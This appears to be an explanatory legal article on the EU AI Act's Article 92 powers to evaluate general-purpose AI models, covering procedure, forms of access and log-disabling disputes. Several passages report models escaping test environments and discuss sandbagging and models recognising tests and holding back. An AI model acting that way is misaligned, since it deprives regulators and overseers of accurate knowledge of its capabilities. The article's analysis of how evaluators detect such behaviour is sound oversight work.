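# The EU AI Act's powers to evaluate general-purpose AI models with systemic risk

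## Which models the EU supervises, and who supervises them

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to demand access to a company's general-purpose AI model and to test it. General-purpose models are the kind that run products such as ChatGPT and Claude. The power comes from Article 92 of the Artificial Intelligence Act (the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), and the Commission exercises it through a department called the AI Office. A company that refuses access risks a fine.

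As of early December 2026, the Commission has not announced any evaluation under Article 92. The AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about models that had escaped their test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists in Lisbon that requests for information always come first and that investigations are also possible, as ECO reported in *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Article 92 does not require the Commission to announce an evaluation, so one could already be under way.

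### Models, systems and systemic risk

The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and AI models. A system is a finished product, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants, and a model is the trained core inside it. A law-firm article on Mondaq compares a high-risk system to a supersonic aircraft and a powerful general-purpose model to a jet engine that could go into many aircraft, civilian or military. The rules for systems depend on what people use them for, while the rules for general-purpose models apply regardless of use.

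Under Article 3(63), a general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that companies can build into many different products. Recital 98, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds as a rough guide that a model with at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), trained on a large amount of data, should normally count. The definition excludes models that companies use only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. This exclusion led to the later dispute over models still in testing.

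The heaviest duties apply to general-purpose models that carry systemic risk. Article 3(65) ties systemic risk to the "high-impact capabilities" of such models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, through the model's reach or through foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread at scale as other companies build on the model. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples that include incidents with chemical, biological or nuclear materials, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation of people, damage to fundamental rights, and AI that escapes human control.

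A general-purpose model is classed as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission designates it. Under Article 51, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Chapter V General-Purpose AI Models*, a model is presumed to have such capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. A chip performing a thousand trillion of them every second would need more than 300 years to reach the threshold, so developers use thousands of chips at once. European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from March 2025, cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that such a training run costs tens of millions of euros.

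Computing power is a crude stand-in for capability, but it is useful because a company knows the figure, at least roughly, before training ends, whereas nobody knows what a model can do until someone tests it. The legislators evidently expected the threshold to become outdated, since Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend it when better algorithms or more efficient hardware make that necessary. The threshold is still 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*. Under Article 52(2), a provider can challenge the presumption by arguing that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite the amount of computation behind it.

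The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. It can do so on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, a formal warning from its panel of scientific experts. Its criteria include the training data, the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can access. A provider can later give reasons and ask for a reassessment, according to the Act's preamble, as cited in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*.

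Article 52 requires providers to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that a model will meet it. Companies reserve computing capacity well in advance, so they can know that a model will meet the threshold before they finish training it. The Commission may therefore learn of a model months before customers do.

### What providers owe

Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and to give this to the AI Office or national authorities on request. The provider must also give companies that build on the model the information they need, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models don't have to keep the technical documentation or supply information to those companies, unless the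 model poses systemic risk.

Article 55 places further duties on providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate their models using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect both the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. Providers are therefore the first to test their own models, but Article 92 allows the Commission to conduct its own evaluations.

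Most of these rules apply once a model is placed on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time in the course of business, whether paid or free. The same rules apply to providers from any country, including American and Chinese companies. A company also places its model on the market when it builds the model into its own product and sells that product. The Act exempts models used purely for internal purposes, but the Commission stated in its 2025 answers that this exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. Some duties, including notification, already apply during development.

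### Who supervises whom

Only the Commission can supervise general-purpose models, so a national authority cannot open its own evaluation of one. Recital 31 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, describes the Commission's competence as exclusive.

The AI Office carries out the supervision. The Commission created it by a decision of 24 January 2024, as Technology's Legal Edge's *Latest wave of obligations under the EU AI Act take effect* (2025) notes, and it is not an independent agency. Under Article 3(47), any reference to the AI Office is a reference to the Commission, so a demand for access from the Office is legally a demand from the Commission. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can now request information and documents from model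 providers, obtain access to a model for evaluation, require corrective measures, and impose fines.

Two bodies advise the AI Office. The AI Board is made up of representatives of the member states, and the Office must consult it before an evaluation, but the Board has no veto. The scientific panel has 60 independent experts, who first met shortly before enforcement began. The panel can also issue qualified alerts, which may lead to a designation or an evaluation. In addition, the Office has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser, and his job includes model testing.

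National authorities supervise most AI systems. If a travel agency builds a booking assistant on an OpenAI model, the national authority supervises the assistant and the AI Office supervises the model. If OpenAI sells its own assistant built on its own model, the AI Office generally supervises both. Since the July 2026 amendments, it generally supervises both even when the model and the system come from different companies in the same corporate group. The AI Office also supervises AI systems in the very large online platforms and search engines the Commission has designated under the EU's Digital Services Act. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees the EU's own institutions.

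Officials have different powers over models and systems. For the AI systems it supervises, the AI Office gained the power in July 2026 to enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. Article 92, which covers models, deals with access to the model and has no such provision.

It is doubtful that the AI Office has enough staff for this work. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The July 2026 amendments added a sentence entitling the AI Office to "adequate resources", but it gives no figure and does not change the EU's budget procedure. Evaluating a leading model takes specialists and computing capacity, so a shortage of resources may limit the use of Article 92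 as much as any legal condition does.

### The timetable

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and has applied in stages since. Providers' duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, when it gained powers to demand information, evaluate models and impose fines. The Commission adopted the rules on how evaluations work on 20 July 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, they entered into force on 10 August.

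Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have longer to comply, until 2 August 2027, under Article 111(3), which DATUREX reproduces. Cleary Gottlieb's *EU AI Act* (2025) described the rules as enforceable from August 2026 for new models and from August 2027 for existing ones. The extra year helps frontier companies little, because their most capable models are newer than the cut-off, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos, the subject of much of the argument in 2026.

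The Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, which now start in December 2027 and August 2028. It did not move the dates for general-purpose models or change Articles 51 to 55 or Article 92. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), from late November, gives the unchanged dates for these models as August 2025 for the duties and August 2026 for the power to fine.

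### What a tester learns from an API, weights and source code

"Access to a model" can mean several different things. Article 92 names APIs and source code, and the procedural regulation, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), lists model weights separately, among other forms of access.

To find out whether a model could help someone break into a hospital's computers, the AI Office could have testers build a copy of a hospital network on isolated machines, plant weaknesses in it, and tell the model to break in. How much the testers could conclude would depend on what the provider had given them.

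An API (application programming interface) is a connection through which the testers' software sends inputs to the model and receives its outputs, while the model stays on the provider's servers. The software describes the network to the model, runs the commands the model sends back, returns the results, and repeats this until the model breaks in or runs out of attempts. Many such runs give a success rate for the product as customers use it, with all its safeguards on. If the model refuses the task, the testers don't learn whether it could have done it. They can disguise the request, as an attacker would, but if that also fails, the reason may be that their disguise wasn't good enough.

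Testing a version with fewer safeguards removes much of this doubt. Some safeguards are separate programs that screen requests and answers, and the provider can switch these off for the testers. Others come from training the model to refuse, so the provider has to supply a different version that never had that training or has had it undone. The testers may still work through an API. If, for example, the ordinary version gets into the hospital network in 2 runs out of 100 and the version with fewer safeguards does so in 40, then 40 is the better estimate of the model's skill, and the gap shows how much depends on the safeguards holding.

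Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, billions of them in a large model. Anyone who has them, along with the software to run them and enough specialised chips, can use the model without the provider. With the weights, the testers in the hospital test could train the model further on examples of break-ins and measure how much its success rate rises, which is close to what a thief with a stolen copy would do. They could remove the refusals themselves instead of trusting the provider to have done it properly. They could also study the model's internal activity during a run, for example to look for signs that it recognises a test and holds back, although methods for this are still at an early stage. But weights are the riskiest thing to hand over, because nobody can recall a leaked copy.

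Source code is the human-readable programs that engineers write to train, run or serve a model. It does not contain the weights. Testers who had only the training code would have to repeat the training to get a working model, which would cost tens of millions of euros or more and require the training data. They can, however, read the code to learn how the systems around the model work, such as which requests the cyber filter inspects, what score triggers a block, whether some customers are exempt, and whether the testers' connection passes through the same checks as everyone else's. Test runs alone would give only weak evidence about these things. But reading code is much less useful than running the model for finding out whether it can break into the hospital.

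## Article 92: when the AI Office may evaluate a model

Article 92 gives the AI Office two grounds for evaluating a general-purpose model. It may check whether a provider is complying with the AI Act, but only if the information it has requested from the provider is insufficient. It may also investigate systemic risk, without first requesting information or suspecting the provider of breaking a rule.

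Article 92 requires a prior request for information only for compliance checks, and it does not require a warning from the scientific panel for any evaluation. Accounts of the Act tend to make the systemic-risk ground look narrower than it is. Lawfare's article on the AI Office's powers treats evaluation as the middle step in a sequence that begins with a request for information, and it describes the systemic-risk ground as depending on a warning from the panel. Virkkunen's statement to ECO and other media in November that requests for information always come first fits that sequence, but she was describing how the Commission chooses to work.

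### The text

The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 92* has seven paragraphs. Paragraph 1 sets out the two grounds for an evaluation and obliges the Office to consult the AI Board first. Paragraph 2 lets the Commission appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Under paragraph 3, the Commission may request access to the model through APIs "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Paragraph 4 lists what the request must contain, and paragraph 5 obliges the provider to comply. Paragraph 6 required the Commission to write detailed rules, which it did in the procedural regulation of July 2026. Paragraph 7 allows a structured dialogue with the provider before any request for access.

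Paragraph 5 is badly drafted. Its opening sentence obliges the provider to supply "the information requested", although the article is about access. The drafters seem to have carried the wording over from Article 91, the power to request information. A provider would probably lose if it argued that it therefore owes the Commission only information, because the next sentence obliges the people who legally represent a company to provide the access, and paragraph 4 mentions fines for failing to provide it. The European Commission's procedural regulation also requires providers to give access without undue delay.

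### Checking compliance

The compliance ground, in point (a) of paragraph 1, covers every general-purpose model, including those without systemic risk. The Office can use it to check compliance with any of the provider's obligations under the Act. For example, if a provider's published summary of its training content left out a group of newspapers, evaluators could test whether the model reproduces long passages from them. If it did, the Office would have something specific to ask about, though not proof of a breach, since the same passages may appear on other websites.

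The Office can use this ground only where "the information gathered pursuant to Article 91 is insufficient". Under Article 91, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*, the Commission can demand the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, and any additional information it needs to assess compliance. The natural reading is that the Commission must have sent at least one such request, because otherwise it would have gathered no information under Article 91 to find insufficient.

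The Act doesn't define "insufficient". The term can be read broadly to cover any information that leaves the compliance question open, even if it is honest and complete. This reading fits the article's purpose better than a narrow one that covers only missing or partial answers. The narrow reading can't be the whole meaning, because a provider could then avoid any evaluation by sending complete paperwork about poor tests. The broad reading makes the condition easy to meet in disputes about what a model can do, because documents describe only the tests the provider chose to run.

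It is less clear whether the Office must ask follow-up questions first. Article 92 doesn't mention them, but proportionality, the general rule that EU bodies may not go further than they need to, suggests that the Office should ask again if one more answer would resolve the question. The Commission has so far tended to do so. In November, Virkkunen told reporters that it had received incident reports from OpenAI and Anthropic but lacked an overall view, and that it had learned of some cases from the press. It responded with more questions, ECO reported, though the information it had might well have counted as insufficient.

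### Investigating systemic risk

Under point (b), the Office may investigate systemic risks at EU level, "in particular following a qualified alert from the scientific panel". The Office can probably act without an alert, because "in particular" normally introduces an example in EU legislation, and point (b) has no explicit condition like the one in point (a), which lets the Office act only "where" its information is insufficient. A provider could still argue that "in particular" makes an alert the normal route, so that the Commission must give special reasons for acting without one. Nothing else in the article supports this argument, although an alert would make the Commission's reasons easier to defend.

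The Office doesn't need to suspect a breach either. A provider that has done everything the Act requires may still have to open its model for evaluation, because point (b) concerns how dangerous the model is. It also sets no minimum level of evidence. By contrast, the Act's rules on AI systems, as amended in 2026, let the Office open a formal non-compliance investigation only where it has "reasonable grounds to suspect" a breach.

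The main limit on Article 92(1)(b) is that it applies only to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. It is disputed whether a model still in testing can count as one.

Provisions outside point (b) also set limits. The Commission must state the purpose of its request for access and the reasons for it, and under the procedural regulation the access must be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation. A request that gave only "systemic risk" as its purpose would be open to challenge in the EU courts.

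### Qualified alerts

Under Article 90, the scientific panel can issue a qualified alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for classification as having systemic risk. The alert must include a contact point at the provider, a description of the facts and the panel's reasons.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the voting rules. Panel members can start preparing an alert without a request from the AI Office. To issue it, they need a simple majority of all the panel's members, which is 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The panel's rules of procedure must also provide for a silence procedure, in which a proposal usually passes unless someone objects by a deadline. If the panel used this procedure for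 alerts, 31 votes would be much easier to reach.

The panel may find it harder to get evidence for an alert than to get the votes. It can't demand documents from a provider, but a member appointed as rapporteur for a task can ask the AI Office to have the Commission request them, with the support of at least a third of the panel. The Office can refuse if it considers the request unnecessary or disproportionate. If it agrees, only the rapporteur and the task's contributors, normally two, may see the documents, so up to 57 other members could have to vote on an alert without having seen the confidential evidence for it. The panel can also hold hearings with outside parties, but the conclusions are public, so hearings are poorly suited to company secrets.

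The Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to use its powers or close the alert. If it asks the panel for more information, the two weeks start only when the information arrives. The European Commission's *Recital 163* describes alerts as triggering follow-ups such as investigations. The binding text in Article 90 is weaker, providing only that the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert. The Office could ask the provider a few questions or do nothing. If it does act, a rapporteur and two contributors from the panel advise the Commission on the measure.

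Point (b) of Article 92 refers only to alerts about a concrete risk, so not every alert is grounds for an evaluation. If the panel warns that an unclassified model meets the conditions for systemic risk, the obvious response is for the Commission to designate it as a model with systemic risk. The Office can then investigate its risks.

The panel's behaviour so far supports few conclusions. The Commission appointed its members only on 1 June 2026, for renewable two-year terms, and they first met in person on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Even if the panel issued an alert, the public might not hear of it, because alerts aren't on the regulation's list of what the panel's secretariat must publish.

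### The steps before access

The table lists the steps in their usual order, but the Office can hold a structured dialogue before or after it consults the Board.

| Step | To check compliance | To investigate systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information under Article 91 | Mandatory, and the result must be insufficient | Optional |
| Qualified alert from the scientific panel | Optional | Optional |
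| Consultation of the AI Board | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Structured dialogue with the provider | Optional | Optional |
| Request for access | Optional, but mandatory if the Commission wants to compel access | Optional, but mandatory if the Commission wants to compel access |
| Legal basis, purpose, reasons, deadline and possible fines | Mandatory in every request for access | Mandatory in every request for access |

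The European Commission's procedural regulation confirms that it can use its investigative powers, including model evaluations, before opening formal proceedings against a provider.

**Consulting the Board.** Article 92 requires the Office to consult the Board, but not to follow its advice or give reasons for departing from it, so the Board has no veto. The Digital Omnibus, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, uses stronger language for codes of practice. When the Commission assesses them, it must take "utmost account of the opinion of the Board", though that isn't a veto either.

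The Office must still consult the Board. If it doesn't, a provider could ask the EU courts to annul the request for access on procedural grounds. Article 92 doesn't specify how much the Office must tell the Board or how long it must wait for a reply. Member states may have more influence in practice than the text gives them, because their representatives also vote on the Commission's implementing rules under the Act.

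Articles 90 and 92 are also slightly inconsistent. After a qualified alert, Article 90 lets the Commission use its powers once it has "informed" the Board, whereas Article 92 requires consultation. Article 90 refers to the powers as the rest of the section lays them down, which for evaluations includes consultation, but the Commission could argue that informing the Board is enough when it acts on an alert. The safe course is to consult every time, which adds little work if the Office asks for the Board's views in the same message that informs it of the alert.

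The structured dialogue covers the provider's internal testing, its safeguards against systemic risk and its other procedures for reducing such risk. Article 92 does not require the provider to take part. The Office can use the talks to work out what to request, for example by learning which versions of a model exist and what equipment is needed to run them. The provider can use them to show that its own tests already answer the Office's question. The drawback is that the provider also learns, perhaps weeks ahead, what the evaluators intend to examine.

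The provider may make promises during the dialogue, but Article 92 has no procedure for making them binding. Only Article 93 has one, and it applies at a later stage, when the Commission is considering whether to order changes to a model. An invitation to a dialogue does have one legal effect, which is to restart the five-year period within which the Commission can fine a provider for past conduct.

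Each request for access must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, the deadline, and the fines for failing to provide access. The Commission therefore has to justify it more fully than a request for information under Article 91, which needs a legal basis and a purpose but no separate statement of reasons. Under the procedural regulation, the request takes the form of a decision, which also specifies the technical means and conditions of access. Access can extend to the model's weights.

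The Commission does not have to allow a minimum amount of time, but it must take the interests of those concerned into account when it sets a deadline. The provider can ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline passes, and the Commission then considers whether a delay would harm the investigation. By contrast, a provider facing preliminary findings that could lead to a fine has at least 21 days to respond.

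The Office can also evaluate a model without requesting access, by downloading public weights or paying for an ordinary API account. Article 92 doesn't define "evaluation", so it is unclear whether the Office must consult the Board before testing a publicly available model. The Office would be wise to consult it if it intends to rely on the results against a provider.

The Commission decides whether to carry out an evaluation, which model to evaluate and when the information it has is insufficient. Article 92 sets no time limit for finishing an evaluation and doesn't require the Commission to publish the results.

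### No power to enter premises

Two older EU laws let the Commission send inspectors into companies. Under Regulation 1/2003, officials enforcing EU competition law can enter business premises, often without warning, to copy records and question staff. The Digital Services Act gives the Commission similar powers over the largest online platforms and search engines.

The Commission has no such power over companies as providers of general-purpose models. Articles 88 to 94, which govern the supervision of these models, don't contain one, and neither does the procedural regulation. Recital 164 lists the AI Office's means of investigating model providers as requests for information, evaluations and requests for measures. The procedural regulation does allow the Commission to request access to the infrastructure that hosts a model. But officials depend on the provider to grant that access, and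 Article 92 doesn't give them the right to enter a data centre if it refuses.

The rules differ for AI systems. While member states were negotiating the Digital Omnibus, Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* described the proposed inspection powers as comparable to those in competition law. The final text, in the new Article 75a, is close to that description. AI Office officials can enter premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If the company obstructs them, national authorities must help, with the police if necessary. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge can check that the inspection is neither arbitrary nor excessive but can't review whether it is necessary.

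These powers cover the AI systems that the Office supervises, including those that model providers build on their own models. The Office could therefore inspect OpenAI's European premises to investigate ChatGPT, but not to investigate the model it runs on.

An inspection of a chatbot could turn up internal test reports on the underlying model. Article 75a limits the use of information from an inspection to "the purpose of this Regulation", which means the whole AI Act, including its rules on models. So the Commission could argue that it may use those reports against the company as a model provider. The company would reply that the AI Office has to announce the subject and purpose of each inspection, and can't announce a chatbot inspection in order to collect evidence about a model. That argument is strong if the Office went looking for the reports and weaker if it found them by chance.

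Even on a generous reading, Article 75a would have limited reach, because it covers only premises in the EU and the leading American providers keep most of their research staff elsewhere. An inspection would also be a poor way to find out what a model can do, since that takes prolonged testing. The Commission does have weaker powers to find out what a company knew. If a provider left a worrying test result out of its documentation, evaluators might reproduce the result, but they would have no right to search the company's files for the original.

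### An invented case

Suppose a company called Ostrel trains a model with more than 10^25 operations and sells it in the EU. A Belgian software firm that builds on the model finds that the model can break into a copy of a hospital network. According to Ostrel's documentation, the model cannot do this. The firm reports the problem through a channel that the AI Office has set up for such companies, as Mätzler notes. A whistleblower could also have raised the suspicion, as could a national authority, which can ask the Commission to use its powers under *Article 88* (activeMind.legal).

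The Office first considers a compliance check. Article 55 requires Ostrel to test its model with state-of-the-art methods, and the Office doubts that it did. The Office must start by requesting information, so it asks for the methods and results of Ostrel's cyber tests. Ostrel answers on time. Its model failed all 40 break-in tasks, but the testers gave it only one attempt at each and left the safety filters on. The Office asks whether Ostrel ran any other tests, and Ostrel says it didn't.

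Ostrel's answers are now complete and may well be honest, but they don't show whether its testing was good enough, because nobody knows how the model would have done with more attempts and no filters. The Office concludes that the information is insufficient and consults the Board. Several member states object that Ostrel could repeat the tests itself at less cost. The Office then holds a structured dialogue with Ostrel, which offers to repeat them within two months. The Office could accept the offer but decides not to wait.

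The Commission sends Ostrel a decision requesting API access to a version without the filters within 15 working days. It gives Article 92(1)(a) and 92(3) as the legal basis and the assessment of Ostrel's testing under Article 55 as the purpose. It cites the single attempts, the filters and the Belgian report as reasons, and states the possible fines. If Ostrel went to court, it would probably argue that the Office should have asked for more information first, but the follow-up question makes that argument much harder to win.

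If the Office relied on systemic risk instead, it could skip both requests for information. Ostrel's model is above the computing threshold and Ostrel hasn't contested its classification, so the Office could consult the Board and go straight to a request for access. The purpose would be to measure how well the model can attack hospital networks and how widely such attacks could spread in the EU. If 31 members of the scientific panel voted for an alert, the Commission could cite the alert among its reasons, but it could send the same request without one. It could also rely on both grounds in a single decision if it gave the purpose and reasons for each. If a court then found that Ostrel's answers had been sufficient, the systemic-risk ground might still support the request.

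The case becomes much harder if Ostrel used only half as much computation and the Commission hasn't designated its model. The Office can't then assume that the model has systemic risk, and the testing duties in Article 55 apply only to models that do. It could argue that the break-in shows high-impact capabilities and that Ostrel should therefore have notified the Commission under Article 52. On that argument, the Office may evaluate the model to check compliance once a request for information has failed to settle the question. Ostrel would answer that the Office is assuming what it has to prove. The Commission would have a stronger case if it designated the model first, using the Belgian report and whatever it could learn from an ordinary customer account.

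## What access the Commission can demand, from an API to model weights

Once the Commission has grounds for an evaluation, Article 2 of the procedural regulation lets it demand almost any kind of access to a model, including access to its weights and any access the provider's own employees have. The Commission must specify the access in a formal decision, and the access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". Industry groups argued that the list of forms of access goes further than the AI Act allows.

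### What the decision must contain

Article 2(1) requires the decision to specify the "technical means, tools, components, and conditions" of access, including the deadline. The regulation doesn't define these terms. In ordinary usage, the technical means would be how evaluators reach the model, such as through an API or a computer at the provider's offices. The tools would be the software they need, such as the provider's own program for running tests. The components would be the parts they want to examine, such as the weights or a safety filter. The conditions would include how many evaluators get access and for how long.

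Recital 1 of the European Commission's procedural regulation gives legal certainty and proportionality as the reasons for requiring this detail. A decision that simply demanded "full access" would leave the provider unsure what to supply, and a court would have trouble judging whether the Commission had asked for too much.

The decision may also set minimum requirements for performance, latency (how long the model takes to respond) and throughput (how much work it can handle in a given time). Performance is a vaguer term and could cover how often the connection fails. These requirements can decide the result of a test. Suppose a model succeeds in 5% of its attempts to break into a network. If the connection is so slow that the evaluators can make only 20 attempts, there is a 36% chance that all 20 fail and the model looks harmless. With 100 attempts, that chance is below 1%.

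The deadline is the date by which the provider must open access. The final regulation sets no minimum for how long access must then last, so the Commission decides this case by case. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, asked for evaluation periods that match the model's complexity and risk. Uuk heads European policy at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Short access is a familiar problem in voluntary testing. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. The Commission can avoid this by writing a longer period into its decision.

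### Six forms of access

Paragraph 2 lists APIs, internal access, source code, model weights, the infrastructure hosting the model, and access to "inspect and modify the system state" while interacting with the model. The Commission can ask for any of these, alone or together, and doesn't have to try an API first.

An ordinary API gives evaluators what Charnock and colleagues call black-box access, meaning they see only the model's output. A provider can also set up the API to return the model's written reasoning, which helps evaluators tell a model that refused a task from one that couldn't do it. The API can also return log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each possible next word. If evaluators already know which command opens a hospital's server, they can use log-probabilities to see how close the model is to producing it, even when the command is too rare to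 turn up in a few hundred runs. Providers have reason to be careful with log-probabilities, because outsiders can use them to work out details of the model's design.

The regulation doesn't define "internal access". It presumably means using the model as the provider's staff do, with versions and test software that customers never get. Evaluators could then check the provider's own results. If a provider reported that its model failed certain hacking tasks, they could rerun those tasks with the same software and see whether the provider had tested its strongest version. With only an API, they could measure a success rate themselves but couldn't tell why it differed from the provider's.

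Source code would show evaluators how the software around the model handles cases they didn't think to test, such as requests from other countries. BSA (2026), a trade association of software companies including Microsoft and OpenAI, argued that mandatory access to source code adds no value and asked the Commission to remove it. That request was unlikely to succeed, because Article 92 names source code.

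Code reveals little about what a model has learned, so evaluators also need to work with the weights. They can then study the model's internal activity and compute gradients, which show how a small change in the weights or the input would alter an answer. Gradients also let them search efficiently for inputs that defeat the safeguards. Evaluators can also train the model further to check for sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does worse than it could. If a little training on hacking exercises raises the model's success rate much more than new learning could plausibly explain, the model probably had the skill already.

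Uuk argues for including weights by citing METR, an organisation that tests AI models, which described its own evaluation of OpenAI's o3 as "not robust to sandbagging by the model". This is good evidence that an ordinary API is not enough. It is weaker evidence that the weights are needed, because Uuk says METR lacked access to the model's internal reasoning, and a provider can make written reasoning available through an API.

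Access to the infrastructure that hosts a model would let evaluators check whether the weights they examined are the ones customers use. They could compare a digital fingerprint of the file they tested with that of the file on the provider's servers. They could also check who can log in to those servers and copy the weights, which is relevant to the provider's duty under Article 55 to protect the model and its physical infrastructure.

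Many providers rent these machines from cloud companies and, as BSA pointed out, may have no right to give the Commission access. BSA added that independent parties may run thousands of copies of an openly published model. It asked the Commission to limit this access to infrastructure that the provider owns or controls, and otherwise to deal directly with the hosting company. The final text does neither. Article 92 places its duties on the provider, so a cloud company could refuse the evaluators access without breaching the article. The provider would then have to argue that it had done what it could.

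"System state" is another undefined term. It probably means everything a running system holds at a given moment, such as hidden instructions, conversation memory, tool results and filter settings. Evaluators could inspect it to see what reached the model after the surrounding software had processed their request. They could also modify it to test what causes the model's behaviour. For example, they could stop a simulated attack halfway, delete a file name that reveals that the hospital is fake, and let the model continue. If the model had been holding back and now breaks in, it had probably recognised the test.

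BSA wanted to delete the word "modify", arguing that Article 92 is a power to evaluate, not to intervene. It feared that officials might alter a live model. Altering a live model would be hard to justify as evaluation, but an experiment on a separate copy doesn't affect customers. The final text also refers to changes "during interaction with the model", which fits the evaluators' own sessions better than the whole service.

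### Employee access and obstacles to testing

Under the regulation, access may include, but isn't limited to, "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". In a large AI company, most employees can use unreleased features, fewer can train a model, and perhaps only a handful can copy the weights. The Commission could ask for the same access as any of these groups, or for access that no employee has, such as a new connection built for the evaluation.

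PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) reports that AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, objected that this standard varies between providers. A company that gives its researchers wide access would have to open more to the Commission than one that restricts their access. The objection is fair, but the clause also makes it hard for a provider to claim that a form of access is technically impossible or too dangerous if its own engineers use it every day. The clause concerns access to the model, so it doesn't entitle evaluators to read employees' email.

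Providers must also ensure that access "is not subject to technical or other constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation". Examples of technical constraints include limits on the number of requests and automatic systems that suspend an account for asking about hacking. "Other constraints" could include contract terms, such as a clause that forbids evaluators to test for certain risks. Minor inconveniences, such as having to log in with a security key, would be acceptable because they do not "materially" impede an evaluation. A limit of 20 attempts would not be acceptable if the test needs 100.

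The ban on constraints may also settle whether evaluators can demand a version without safeguards. Uuk asked for a clause that expressly covered the model both with its safeguards and before the provider applied them. The final regulation has no such clause, so a provider could argue that an internal version without safeguards is a different model from the one in the decision. The Commission could reply that refusal training and filters are technical constraints on the same model, and that they impede an evaluation of what it can do. The Commission's reading seems better, at least where the provider's staff already use a version without safeguards.

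### Switching off the provider's logs

Under paragraph 3, the Commission may require the provider to disable any logging that could record the Commission's access to the model, but only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. AI companies routinely record the requests they receive, so the provider could read the evaluators' questions. It could then train the model to do well on them, which would make any later test with the same questions worthless. Uuk supported the clause, warning that providers could watch the testing and adapt the model's behaviour.

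Industry groups objected to the clause on security grounds. CCIA Europe's *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026), the response of a trade association for computer, communications and internet companies, argues that the clause conflicts with the provider's duty under Article 55 to keep its model secure. Companies use logs to detect intruders, and other laws may require them to keep those logs. BSA added that without logs a provider can't check whether evaluators used their access only for the stated purpose.

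Actuaries, who use AI models to price insurance and calculate pensions, also objected. The Actuarial Association of Europe's *Response to the European Commission Consultation on the Draft Implementing Regulation* (2026) supported strong scrutiny of models but noted that inspectors usually want a record of what they did. Without one, the Commission might struggle to prove its findings if it later took measures against the provider.

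The Commission can solve that last problem by keeping its own records, which the clause doesn't prevent. But a provider that disputed the results would then depend on its opponent's records. The condition that logs may be disabled only as far as necessary is a reasonable compromise. To keep test questions secret, the provider has to stop recording what the evaluators type and what the model answers. It can usually still record who logged in, when, and whether anyone copied a large file. BSA suggested a logging protocol agreed by both sides, and the Commission could include one in the conditions of its decision.

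A complete blackout would be much harder to defend if evaluators had access to weights on the provider's ordinary servers, because the provider would have to stop monitoring its most valuable files while outsiders were using them. Moving the evaluation to separate machines, as CCIA Europe proposed, would reduce the conflict by letting the provider keep full logging everywhere else.

### Does access to weights mean a copy?

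Article 2 does not specify whether "access to model weights" means that the provider sends the Commission a copy or that evaluators work with the weights on the provider's machines. The difference hardly matters for a model whose weights are already public, but it is probably the most sensitive point in the regulation for a closed model.

The Commission's decision specifies the means and conditions of access. The provider has no right to choose how access is given, but it can argue for a different method during a structured dialogue, if there is one, and can challenge the decision in the EU courts. For information shared in real time through an API, Article 14 provides that the Commission "may invite" the provider to suggest alternatives before it decides, but this invitation, like the dialogue, is optional.

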